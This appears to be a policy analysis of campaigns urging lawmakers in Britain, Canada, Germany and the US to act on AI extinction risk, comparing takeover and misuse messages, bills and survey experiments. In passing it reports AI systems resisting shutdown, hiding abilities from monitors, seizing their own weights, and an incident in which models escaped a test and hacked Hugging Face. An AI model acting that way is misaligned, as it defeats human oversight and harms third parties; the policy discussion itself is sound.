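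The Canadian government has moved less than its parliament. On 22 September Canada joined 19 other countries at the United Nations in calling for stronger oversight of AI, while the United States rejected any push to regulate it, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). Oversight is much weaker than the prohibition that the statement calls on Canada to negotiate. A ban would also achieve little if Canada agreed it only with countries that weren't going to build superintelligence anyway. ControlAI argues that a large enough coalition could put pressure on the rest, for instance through sanctions, so it wants to brief lawmakers in many countries at once.

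### Germany

ControlAI has briefed German lawmakers, but with few public results so far. In March 2026 Miotti reported that it had briefed more than 100 lawmakers in Canada and Germany combined, with one employee in each country. Canada accounted for about 89 around that time, so probably a dozen or two were German, in a Bundestag of 630 members.

By April 2026, ControlAI had a version of its campaign statement for Germany, with one supporter, the Social Democrat Matthias David Mieves. It was plainly unfinished. Writing in English, ControlAI referred to "protecting Germans" but then called on Canada to negotiate the ban and invited members of the House of Lords to sign. Mieves may well support the campaign, but it is hard to say what he agreed to. In August, ControlAI gave the number of its supporters in Britain and Canada but gave no figure for Germany.

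PauseAI's German branch has an entry in the Bundestag's lobbying register, *Internationales Abkommen für eine sichere und kontrollierbare Entwicklung fortgeschrittener KI-Systeme* (2026), that calls for a ban on superintelligence under international law. The conditions for lifting the ban are much the same as in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement. An international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would have to approve training runs. The entry doesn't show whether any lawmaker has met the group or agreed with it.

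Some German lawmakers took an interest without any visible help from campaigners. In Deutscher Bundestag's *Risiken durch autonomes Verhalten von KI-Systemen* (2025), the government answers questions from the far-right AfD, based on two recent incidents, about AI systems that act on their own. The AfD's interest could be awkward for ControlAI because the other parties refuse to work with the AfD. A German list of supporters from left to right, like the Canadian one, might therefore lose more names than it gained.

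### The European Union and other countries

In December 2025, Alfour told the Canadian House of Commons committee that ControlAI had also "engaged lawmakers" in the EU. He may have meant members of the European Parliament, or only national politicians in countries such as Germany. ControlAI has announced no supporters or debates in the EU. It would also need to ask for something different from what it asks for in Britain, because the EU's AI Act already puts binding duties on the developers of the most powerful models.

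ControlAI plans to work in every G7 country. Miotti and colleagues say that $50 million a year would pay for a campaign as large as the British one in each of them and in the EU's institutions, and that about $5 million more would put at least one person in nearly every G20 country. They expect to be able to repeat Canada's results in at least some of these places, because fewer lobbyists compete there for politicians' attention. They may be right, but few of those countries have a scientist of Bengio's standing, or a former colleague of such a scientist who could visit legislators' offices. In August 2026 ControlAI reported briefings in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany, but none in the other G7 countries.

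## How have misuse and security messages fared with the same lawmakers?

In the summer of 2026, members of the US House of Representatives proposed three bipartisan measures on dangerous AI that stopped short of a ban. The sponsors talked about catastrophes, hackers and competition with China rather than extinction. Sanders and Casar announced their superintelligence ban in the same Congress that September, so this is about the closest comparison available in Washington between the takeover message and milder ones. None of these proposals has become law, so the comparison mostly shows which lawmakers were willing to sponsor which proposals.

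### What lawmakers raise unprompted

On 16 April 2026 a House Oversight subcommittee invited AI executives and academics to a roundtable on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". The roundtable wasn't about a particular bill, and members could raise whatever worried them. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026), an article on the website of one participant, reports what eight of the members said.

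James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, worried that federal employees were giving sensitive data to chatbots. William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, asked about pornographic images that use a real person's likeness. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, brought up AI's energy consumption and its use in the war with Iran. Two other Democrats, Min and Maxwell Frost, feared upheaval if Congress did nothing. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, was mostly delighted. He compared one company's automated factories to *Star Trek* and asked how districts could attract AI firms.

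Only one of the eight asked about anything like extinction. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether anyone on the panel thought "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, told the members, "I don't think it's going to kill us," though he wanted the government to fund safety research seriously.

John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, had the stranger worry that an AI system might decide lethal force was immoral and stop American forces from using it. He too feared a machine that wouldn't obey, but someone with that fear would want more obedient military AI and would have no reason to slow its development.

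Many members were uneasy about Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted because it was so good at hacking. Campaigners who warn of hackers therefore start with an already worried audience, while those who warn of AI takeover usually have to introduce the subject. This evidence is a reporter's selection from one meeting, and someone may have briefed Crane beforehand. But it fits García Martínez's experience in London, where few lawmakers had thought about superintelligence before she arrived.

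Congress has also acted on the misuse message by passing the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which the president signed in May 2025. The act targets intimate images shared without consent, including ones made with AI. It is the only enacted law in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list that runs to early August 2026. Victims of these images could tell Congress what had happened to them, but people who warn about AI-assisted bioweapons have no such victims to bring and no comparable law.

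### The Great American AI Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June with two more members of each party. In the announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), all six talked in general terms about innovation, security, jobs or "emerging risks", and none mentioned losing control of AI. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said America shouldn't "regulate ourselves into falling behind China" with fifty different state laws.

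The draft's main duties would fall on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, they would have to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, and pay a licensed independent organisation to check their work. They would also have to report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Fines could reach $1 million a day. In return, the draft would bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Other parts of the draft cover school lessons, mass layoffs, fraud and liquid cooling for data centres.

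The bill's audit rules cover loss of control over AI, but no one used that concern to promote the bill. A question-and-answer document from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) lists loss of control among the dangers that auditors would assess, after cyberattacks, biological threats and help with making weapons of mass destruction.

Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois cover models that use deception to evade their developers' controls or monitoring. The federal draft leaves such deception out of its list of critical safety incidents, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A company might still have to report such a case, because the draft doesn't require that anyone was harmed, but people worried about AI takeover see deception as one of the main things regulators should hear about.

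Most of the recorded opposition was to limiting state AI laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on such laws. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed its limit on state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). The leaders of House Democrats' AI commission, who include Ted Lieu, also opposed the draft. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers didn't expect it to get out of committee.

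The sponsors then narrowed their request, introducing the part about the most powerful models on 23 July as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill keeps the audits and incident reports and still aims to replace a patchwork of state rules. Trahan's office says several independent AI safety organisations have endorsed it.

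### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day. It is the closest of the three proposals to the takeover message. POLITICO quoted Lieu warning that the most powerful models could "go rogue" and might "even resist human intervention". Moran, who wants AI to keep advancing, described the aim as "making sure humans keep the capability to control the technology we build".

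Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the most expensive models would have to be able to stop those models running, cut off users and shut the systems down. They would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it. If the Secretary of Homeland Security determined that an incident had happened, he or she could order a proportionate response, up to a complete shutdown. A company could appeal, but would have to obey in the meantime or risk a fine of up to $20 million a day.

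Four kinds of event count as an incident:

- An AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It hides its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and at least ten people die or the damage reaches $100 million.
- A "loss-of-control scenario" occurs, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend.

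Examples of the last kind include an AI that changes its own safety restrictions without permission, or gains access to its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. This definition is much broader than the usual one, in which people can no longer correct or stop the system. An incident could count as a loss-of-control scenario even if the company regained control within minutes. The broader definition makes sense in a bill about shutdowns, because an order to switch off an AI system might achieve nothing once people had truly lost control of it.

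ControlAI supports the bill, although it would do less about superintelligence itself. Its emergency orders apply only after an incident, so the Secretary couldn't act on a forecast. The powers it lists mostly concern models already in operation, and it contains no general halt to training more capable ones.

Although Lieu signed the 2023 statement on extinction, his bill doesn't mention extinction and sets its threshold for a disaster at ten deaths. He may well have been thinking about extinction when he wrote it, but a colleague who thinks extinction is a fantasy can still vote for it.

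### The Stop Rogue AI Act

The bill by Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, addresses AI agents that employees and suppliers now install on company networks, where the security staff may not know about them. This danger is more ordinary than the AI takeover that the bill's title suggests.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology would have a year to publish standards for finding these agents, checking who built them, recording what they do and cutting off their access. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the standards would be voluntary for most organisations, with pressure on federal contractors to meet them, but Gottheimer's office says contractors and federal agencies would have to build in the safeguards.

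The bill seems to have had another name at some point. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026) quotes a supporter, the security company Palo Alto Networks, calling it the "AI Agent Standardization and Security Act", which describes its contents better. GoDaddy, which sells internet domain names, and Infoblox, which helps companies manage theirs, also support the bill. Infoblox is especially pleased that the standards would build on the domain name system.

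The bill would be useful despite these companies' obvious commercial interest, because a business would be safer if it knew which agents were on its network. But the bill has very little to do with whether a developer can control the models it is building, and a lawmaker who sponsored it could feel that they had dealt with rogue AI.

### What the OpenAI incident did for each message

Lieu and Moran introduced their bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face. The text of the bill is dated 13 July, so Lieu already had a draft more than a week before the public knew about the incident.

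The incident gave Rep. Ted Lieu a better argument for passing the bill quickly. In early August he told CNBC that Congress needed to pass it that year because advanced models were already hacking companies without authorisation, according to his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add rules on containing AI models to the FRONTIER Act and have a committee take it up in September, according to Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026). Casar led dozens of lawmakers in demanding answers from OpenAI and Anthropic, Common Dreams reported, and was dissatisfied with their answers.

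The incident helped both messages. Campaigners who warned of takeover had relied heavily on laboratory experiments, and could now point to a real company that AI systems had attacked without anyone telling them to. People who warned about cyberattacks could cite a new victim. Lawmakers could accept the same facts and disagree about the lesson, because the incident didn't show that such systems could permanently escape control.

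Sanders tried to make sure colleagues heard the larger lesson. According to IAPP, he planned a closed briefing in mid-September for members of both parties with Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had helped investigate the hack. Cotra's presence would have helped because she could describe an incident that had already happened.

None of the moderate bills fully covers the incident. Lieu's bill excludes anything that happens during "structured testing", so that companies can look for bad behaviour without triggering a shutdown. The OpenAI agents were in a test when they got out, and lawyers could argue about whether what happened next still counted as testing. Gottheimer's standards might have helped Hugging Face notice intruders but wouldn't have required OpenAI to contain its models.

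By 16 September, ten members of the House, seven Democrats and three Republicans, had signed a letter asking their leaders to act. Lieu and Obernolte both signed, despite their different bills. *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), a press release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, mentions AI companies' warnings about "existential risks", but the passages it quotes from the letter refer instead to economic and national security, critical infrastructure and the financial system. The signatories called the recent incidents "warning shots" before "true catastrophes", which could fit a message about either extinction or security.

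The House passed an AI-related bill that day, but it was about how data centres affect electricity costs. The next day, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor.

### Does security language carry the concern into law?

Some campaigners hope that security language will let lawmakers act against AI takeover without talking about extinction. This has worked in a few draft bills. The Kill Switch Act would amend the Homeland Security Act and put the Department of Homeland Security in charge, but most of its triggers are things an AI system might do on its own. Sobel's British bill also treats superintelligence as a security threat, and would ban it.

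A bill with a title about beating other countries can still be about control. An earlier bipartisan Senate bill, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, would have created an office to test the most powerful models before release. MacKenzie, in *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, says it covered misalignment as well as misuse.

In the days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Ted Cruz described the Senate bill he was negotiating with Amy Klobuchar and John Thune as addressing "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", according to Semafor. If the text matches that description, a warning about AI takeover will have helped produce a bill about misuse. But Cruz may simply have named the dangers his followers would recognise, and Klobuchar spoke more broadly of "the risks posed by AI systems".

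Discussions of security also easily become discussions of China, as happened with Houchin. The Great American AI Act draft would have the United States form coalitions with friendly governments to set AI standards, but would exclude China unless American trade officials certified that it was following World Trade Organization rules. Excluding China may be reasonable for technical standards, but an agreement to prevent superintelligence would have to include it. A lawmaker who sees AI as a contest with China may find such an agreement harder to support.

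The term "kill switch" has had an awkward reception abroad too. After the White House abruptly restricted some new American models, foreign governments worried that Washington could cut off AI systems they relied on. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, had asked diplomats to push back on talk of a kill switch, according to a Reuters report that POLITICO cited. The day after the report appeared, Lieu and Moran introduced a bill with that name, which foreign governments may see as a threat even if Congress sees it as a safeguard.

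The security message has at least led to forceful action by the executive branch. On 12 June the Commerce Department issued an export control order that led to Anthropic's two most powerful models going offline. Officials had decided that the models' safeguards were too weak to prevent catastrophic cyberattacks. No campaign about AI takeover has secured comparable action from the federal government. But Lieu argues that the order shows existing security powers are poorly suited to AI, because officials had to improvise with a trade rule that offered no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown.

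Takeover concerns fade in drafting partly because nobody has agreed how to measure them. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) reviews a proposal for federal law that OpenAI published in June. The company treated AI as a matter of national security and kept loss of control on its list of severe risks, along with AI that speeds up its own development. Khan points out that these two risks have no accepted tests. The law would include the concern about loss of control but give the government little power to act on it. The government would have to evaluate models before release but couldn't block them, and a company could go ahead if the evaluators missed their deadline.

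Lieu's bill partly avoids this problem because an official wouldn't need to calculate the probability of a takeover, only to establish that a model had, for example, interfered with an instruction to shut down. A campaigner deciding whether to support a security bill can learn much more from the acts that trigger it than from its title.

### Separating the message from the request

The proposals look like this side by side:

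| Proposal | Message | Legal force | Sponsors from both parties? | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, then FRONTIER Act | Catastrophic risk and American leadership | Compulsory audits and incident reports | Yes | Draft; FRONTIER Act introduced in the House |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Loss of control as a security threat | Compulsory shutdown capability, emergency orders | Yes | Introduced in the House |
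| Stop Rogue AI Act | Unknown AI agents on networks | Voluntary for most organisations | Yes | Introduced in the House |
| Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune bill | Biological and nuclear threats, according to Cruz | Not public in September | Yes | Draft |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Machines that people can't control | Ban and pause, with prison sentences | No, an independent and a Democrat | Introduced |
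| UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill | Superintelligence as a security threat | Ban, with prison sentences | Labour MP; supporters from several parties | Introduced in the Commons |

Every American proposal in the table except the ban has both a Republican and a Democrat behind it. This may be because the softer messages are more persuasive, or because they come with smaller requests. A Republican who declined to sponsor the ban might have disliked the warning, the pause on advanced AI, the prison sentences or the idea of appearing beside Bernie Sanders. Sanders also presented the bill as a way to stop "AI oligarchs", which probably made it less appealing to Republicans who might otherwise have been interested.

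A few cases break the usual pairing of soft message and small request, and they suggest that the request matters more than the message. The Kill Switch Act combines a fairly strong message about control with a moderate request, and a conservative Texan co-wrote it. The Great American AI Act draft had a much gentler message but ran into trouble over state laws. A separate Obernolte bill makes a small request, since it would write into law a federal AI standards office that already exists. It cleared the House science committee in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

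This is thin evidence. Lieu and Moran are only two people, and both took loss of control seriously before 2026. Their bill shows only that a Republican can accept that part of the message, not what happens when a sponsor says outright that AI could kill everyone. The timing also differs. Obernolte and Trahan released their draft seven weeks before the OpenAI disclosure, while Sanders and Casar announced theirs six weeks after it, when colleagues had more reason to be alarmed.

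The British bill also complicates the comparison. Conservatives such as Lord Goldsmith signed the letter supporting a ban, so a ban can draw support from both sides of politics. But signing a letter is easier than sponsoring a bill, and ControlAI had talked to British lawmakers for more than a year before asking them to sign.

A cleaner test would compare two bills that impose the same legal duties for different reasons. For example, both could create a shutdown power, with one citing extinction risk and the other citing foreign hackers. Lawmakers have little reason to write such a pair. Survey researchers can run a similar test by pairing the same policy with different warnings, but they usually survey voters rather than lawmakers.

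## What do message experiments show?

Voters tend to respond less to short warnings about extinction from AI than to warnings about its effects on jobs, children or the environment. The researchers controlled which warnings people saw, so they could isolate the effect of the message more easily than someone comparing bills in Congress, where sponsors choose the message and the request together. However, none of the experiments described here measured how lawmakers or their staff responded.

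### Which harms move people to act

In March 2026, Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, reported a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults. Participants read about harms from AI, and the researchers then measured how willing they were to act. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards.

In a funding proposal on Manifund, a website for charitable grants, the group wrote that most people tell pollsters that AI worries them, but few of them join a campaign. To study this problem, it planned to compare harms such as job losses, warfare, surveillance and extinction, and to measure both intentions and actions such as signing a petition.

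Environmental harm scored 100 on the resulting index of willingness to act, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest of all the harms tested. The score of exactly 100 suggests that the researchers scaled the index to the top harm. If so, 14 doesn't mean that 14 per cent of readers would act, and the scaling can make a modest difference in behaviour look large. By the end of the study, more than a quarter of all participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation, so quite a few of the people who read about extinction may have signed it.

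People may not be most willing to act on the harm that worries them most. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) reported that people in Social Change Lab's research were most concerned about AI-enabled warfare, such as drones that kill without meaningful human oversight. The network inferred that warfare was the most likely cause of protest, but environmental harm ranked highest on the index of willingness to act.

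The news also affects these answers. During the trial, people were angry about sexualised images made with Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, and many more participants wrote about children's safety in the week when the scandal peaked.

Actual protests loosely fit the survey result. About 300 people came to PauseAI's biggest march, in London in February 2026, while more than 1,800 signed a petition against one proposed data centre in a small town in Pennsylvania. But signing a petition is much easier than marching, and the Pennsylvania signers were trying to stop a building near their homes.

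### Picking the best and worst message

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* used a different method, and messages about extinction again ranked last. On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans compared 18 short messages, three each on jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. The aim was to learn which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

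Each person answered 15 questions. In each one, they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling, so they saw each message about three times on average. A message scores well if people pick it as the most compelling more often than the least, and it scores zero if they pick it equally often as each. Pollsters use this method, called maximum difference scaling, because people who rate messages one at a time tend to give them all high marks.

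Jobs was the highest-scoring theme. Children came next, and the three messages about them did about equally well. Weapons of mass destruction had modest scores, while people more often picked the other three themes as the least compelling. One strange message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, lowered the average for mental health, which would otherwise have been zero. Existential risk scored lowest overall.

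According to the paper's abstract, existential risk did worst in every demographic group. But in the detailed results, it came last or second to last in most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The result for weapons of mass destruction, a misuse danger, is the most relevant to campaigners who must choose between the misuse message and the takeover message. The weapons message did better than the existential risk message, though not especially well, and appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Its appeal to Trump voters is at least consistent with which bills Republicans in Congress have sponsored.

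Respondents had to call one of the four messages the least compelling even if they found all four alarming, so a low score doesn't show that a message puts people off or that they disbelieve it. The paper also acknowledges that it could test only a few of the messages a campaigner might write. A sentence is enough to remind people that they could lose their job, but hardly enough to explain how an AI system could escape human control, so the short format probably put the takeover message at a disadvantage.

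Even the winning theme, jobs, may not produce much political action. People in focus groups cared a great deal about jobs, but they rarely connected their own job with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Two of the paper's four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes as a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety. The two wanted to promote campaigning on everyday harms, and the test supports that strategy. But they also believe the existential risk is real and want governments to reduce it, so they had no obvious reason to want warnings about it to fail.

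One paper offers three explanations for why warnings about AI fail. People avoid thinking about their own death, they underestimate how quickly something grows when it keeps doubling, and they respond best to things they can connect with their own lives. All three are plausible, but the paper acknowledges that it has no direct evidence of these effects in warnings about AI.

They also discuss a counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that they credit with influencing opinion and policy. They argue that its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War, whereas nobody has lived through an AI takeover. If that is right, the takeover message might do better once people have seen something resembling the danger. The message test was run before the OpenAI incident and the warnings of September 2026, so a repeat might give a different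 result.

### Beliefs, present harms and policy

Some critics of the takeover message worry that people who hear about extinction will care less about harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain.

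In one experiment, participants in three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions. One group read about existential risks from AI, another about its immediate harms and the third about its benefits, while a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in style. Participants then rated AI's capabilities, how likely various outcomes were and how much each would matter.

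The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third, on a scale from 1 to 5. Concern about present harms didn't reliably fall. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which was almost statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The larger third study found no such drop.

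Participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, but that the two would have about the same impact if they happened. Many participants probably didn't picture the death of everyone on Earth, even after reading the headlines, since someone who did would be unlikely to rate it about as bad as biased software. A campaigner with 45 minutes can at least explain what extinction means.

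The finding is only partly reassuring for lawmakers. A voter can worry about deepfakes and superintelligence at the same time, but a committee that spends months on one has less time for the other. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments count against a simple distraction effect in individuals, but says they leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

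Most of this research measures beliefs or willingness to campaign, while lawmakers have to decide which policies to support. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants about petitions and AI policies, but their article concentrates on beliefs about risk. Wilson, who wants a mass movement for AI safety, asked about policy in a pilot study. After about three minutes with material on catastrophic risks from AI, 80 per cent of participants said they had become more supportive of federal regulation, including 32 per cent who said they had become much more supportive.

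Those figures are probably too high, because they rely on people's own accounts of how their views changed, and anyone who has just read a warning about AI can guess which answer the researcher hopes for. But they suggest that a message can raise support for a law even if it persuades few people to join a campaign. ControlAI needs lawmakers to support a law, so its briefings may depend more on raising support than on persuading people to join.

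### From a survey to a lawmaker's office

Citizens in these studies consider giving their own time to a cause that millions of others could take up instead. They can oppose a data centre at the next planning meeting, but it is hard to see what one person should do about superintelligence. A lawmaker can question a minister about it next week. If messages about extinction score badly partly because readers feel helpless, they should do better with lawmakers, who have some power, especially when the campaigner brings a list of things lawmakers could do.

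The messenger and the length of the message also differ. A survey participant who wonders how a computer program could kill everyone gets no answer, while García Martínez has most of an hour to answer that doubt. This probably makes her message more persuasive than a headline, but it also makes a lawmaker's agreement harder to interpret, since people find it easier to reject a sentence on a screen than a pleasant visitor waiting for a reply.

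Better-informed people may react differently as well. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a study that gave AI experts one of four readings at random. The readings were computer scientist Stuart Russell's summary of the fear of losing control of AI, an older essay by Bill Joy on the dangers of other technologies, a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a *WIRED* article about preventing misuse that didn't mention existential risk. Researchers could run a similar experiment with staffers, which would be much easier than arranging meetings with legislators. They would learn how staffers react to an argument, but not what the office does afterwards.

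Lawmakers also have more to gain and lose than survey participants, who can anonymously call extinction the most compelling message. An MP who says the same thing in Parliament may face ridicule from colleagues or questions from a local newspaper. But Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, points out that politicians are particularly afraid of being blamed for a disaster they were warned about and did nothing to prevent. Since a briefing is such a warning, this fear could make lawmakers take a small chance of catastrophe more seriously than voters do, though a briefing about engineered viruses would have the same effect.

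Nearly half of the British lawmakers who hadn't already signed ControlAI's statement did so after a briefing. The message that came last in both surveys evidently doesn't stop lawmakers from agreeing to a moderate request when somebody explains it in person. ControlAI's figures can't show whether a misuse briefing would have persuaded more of them or fewer.

### Why voters' reactions still count

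A member of Congress who speaks about extinction can at least say that many voters share the fear, citing Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (September 2026). According to Wiblin, large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but the issue isn't yet extremely important to them. Politicians can therefore neglect it without losing votes.

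The environment competes for attention more strongly than it may seem from London. Labow (2026), in *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI*, reports that Americans also worry about how data centres affect electricity prices, power cuts and water supplies, and that they support rules on building data centres. Voters see what they pay for electricity every month, which may help explain why the House of Representatives passed a bill on data centres in September 2026 and none on dangerous AI.

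Private briefings can work even when public interest is low, and low interest may even help them. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* cites research suggesting that when the public pays little attention to an issue, elites and institutions largely determine the policy. A few well-informed lawmakers can then achieve a good deal, but so can an industry with many more lobbyists. The paper's authors expect the industry to win under those conditions, so they want public pressure. A statement or a question in Parliament costs the companies very little. Public support will matter more if lawmakers ever vote on a ban that would cost the companies billions.

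ControlAI evidently agrees that it needs the public as well. Miotti told The Philadelphia Inquirer that there was a "massive awareness gap", and that many people now get their information from online creators. The experiments should worry him if the aim is to move the average voter, but ControlAI's email campaigns depend on the few thousand people who will write to a lawmaker when asked. Those people may be nothing like the average survey participant, so a message can come last on average and still move them more than any other would. The average also hides differences between groups. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass*, based on a survey of 2,911 adults and five focus groups, identifies at least six ways of thinking about AI in Britain, each with its own hopes and limits.

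### An experiment with lawmakers

A fair test would randomly assign lawmakers' offices to hear one message or the other. Every office would get the same invitation to a briefing on the risks of advanced AI, and the researchers would assign the message only after the office had accepted. Otherwise the wording of the invitation might attract different kinds of lawmaker to each group.

An experiment could open half the briefings with AI systems that escape human control, and the other half with people who use AI to attack a power grid or make a biological weapon. The campaigner, the length of the meeting and the explanation of how AI works would stay the same. The request to legislators would also have to stay the same, although it differs between the bills in Congress. For example, campaigners could request the authority to shut down dangerous AI systems, which would suit both openings.

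Samin now thinks campaigners may open with another risk as long as they bring up extinction before the meeting ends. To test his advice, a campaigner would tell two groups of offices about both misuse and extinction, changing only the order. Many cautious campaigners never mention extinction, so testing their approach would require a third group that hears only about misuse.

The researchers would follow the offices for at least a year. People who didn't know which briefing each office had received would record its public acts, such as speeches, questions, signatures, amendments and votes. It would be better to count every act in favour of binding rules for the most powerful AI, and to record separately which danger the lawmaker mentioned, than to use ControlAI's own count of speeches about extinction or superintelligence. The takeover group would almost automatically score higher on that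 count, even if the other group did more to get a law passed.

The main obstacle to testing messages on lawmakers is the limited number of offices. ControlAI's 21 public declarations in Britain in 2026, compared with a little over 160 meetings, suggest that roughly one in ten briefed lawmakers goes on to speak out. If one opening led 10 per cent of lawmakers to act and another led 20 per cent, researchers would need about 200 offices in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards. The total of 400 is roughly the number of lawmakers ControlAI had briefed in all its countries by August 2026. Detecting a difference between 10 and 15 per cent would take nearly 1,400 offices in total, far more than Congress has. Signatures are more common than speeches, so about 270 offices in total would be enough to distinguish a signing rate of one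 in three from a rate of one in two.

Lawmakers also talk to each other, so one who was briefed only on misuse might hear about extinction from a colleague. That would make the two messages' effects seem more alike than they are. Researchers could reduce this problem by giving lawmakers who work closely together the same briefing, but they would then need even more offices. In Canada, the Bloc Québécois endorsed the campaign statement as a party, so its 21 MPs would count as little more than one observation.

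Campaigners would also find it hard to give both briefings equally well. People who joined ControlAI because they fear extinction might sound half-hearted when they talked only about hackers, and some would consider it dishonest to leave out their main concern. A university could instead hire and train people who are comfortable with either message, and have each deliver both.

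## Do briefings change what lawmakers do?

By May 2026, ControlAI had held just over 160 meetings with British lawmakers, and 125 lawmakers had signed its statement. Some had also made speeches, led debates or sponsored an amendment. Nobody knows how many of them would have done so without a briefing, because ControlAI wrote to every lawmaker it could, leaving no group to compare them with.

### Eight other campaigns

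That month, lgonza and a co-author compared the UK campaign with eight others. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, and they disclose its ties to ControlAI. They concluded that ControlAI's outreach was among the fastest and most efficient they had found. They also thought that funding more of it would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce extinction risk from AI.

The closest match to ControlAI's campaign is Zero Hour, a small group that wants Parliament to pass a Climate and Nature Bill. It won the support of 192 MPs and 54 peers in about five and a half years, or about 45 a year. ControlAI gathered 125 names in 16 months, or about 94 a year. The People's Pledge, which began in 2011 and called for a referendum on European Union membership, signed up 87 MPs in a year. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, which began in 2005, got around 200,000 people to write to their MPs, and 412 MPs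 signed a parliamentary motion calling for a climate law.

ControlAI's lead over Zero Hour depends on who counts. Its total includes 32 members of the devolved legislatures and about as many peers as MPs. The picture changes if only MPs count:

| Campaign | MPs who signed | Period | MPs per year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | About 46 | 16 months | 35 | No law yet |
| Zero Hour | 192 | 5.5 years | 35 | No law yet |
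| People's Pledge | 87 | 12 months | 87 | Referendum in 2016 |
| The Big Ask | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 | Climate Change Act 2008 |

ControlAI is then level with Zero Hour and well behind the other two. Even this comparison may favour ControlAI, because the keenest MPs tend to sign early and an average over five and a half years hides a fast start. Comparing each campaign's first 16 months would be fairer.

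The other campaigns had advantages. When Zero Hour began, Parliament had already passed a climate law and declared a climate emergency. The People's Pledge began with 61 per cent of the public supporting a referendum, and Boris Johnson, then mayor of London, signed within ten days. Friends of the Earth had well over a hundred staff. ControlAI had 9 to 15, about three of whom briefed British lawmakers, and most of those lawmakers had never considered its subject. But a new subject can make signing easier, because a party with no position on superintelligence has no reason to tell its MPs not to sign.

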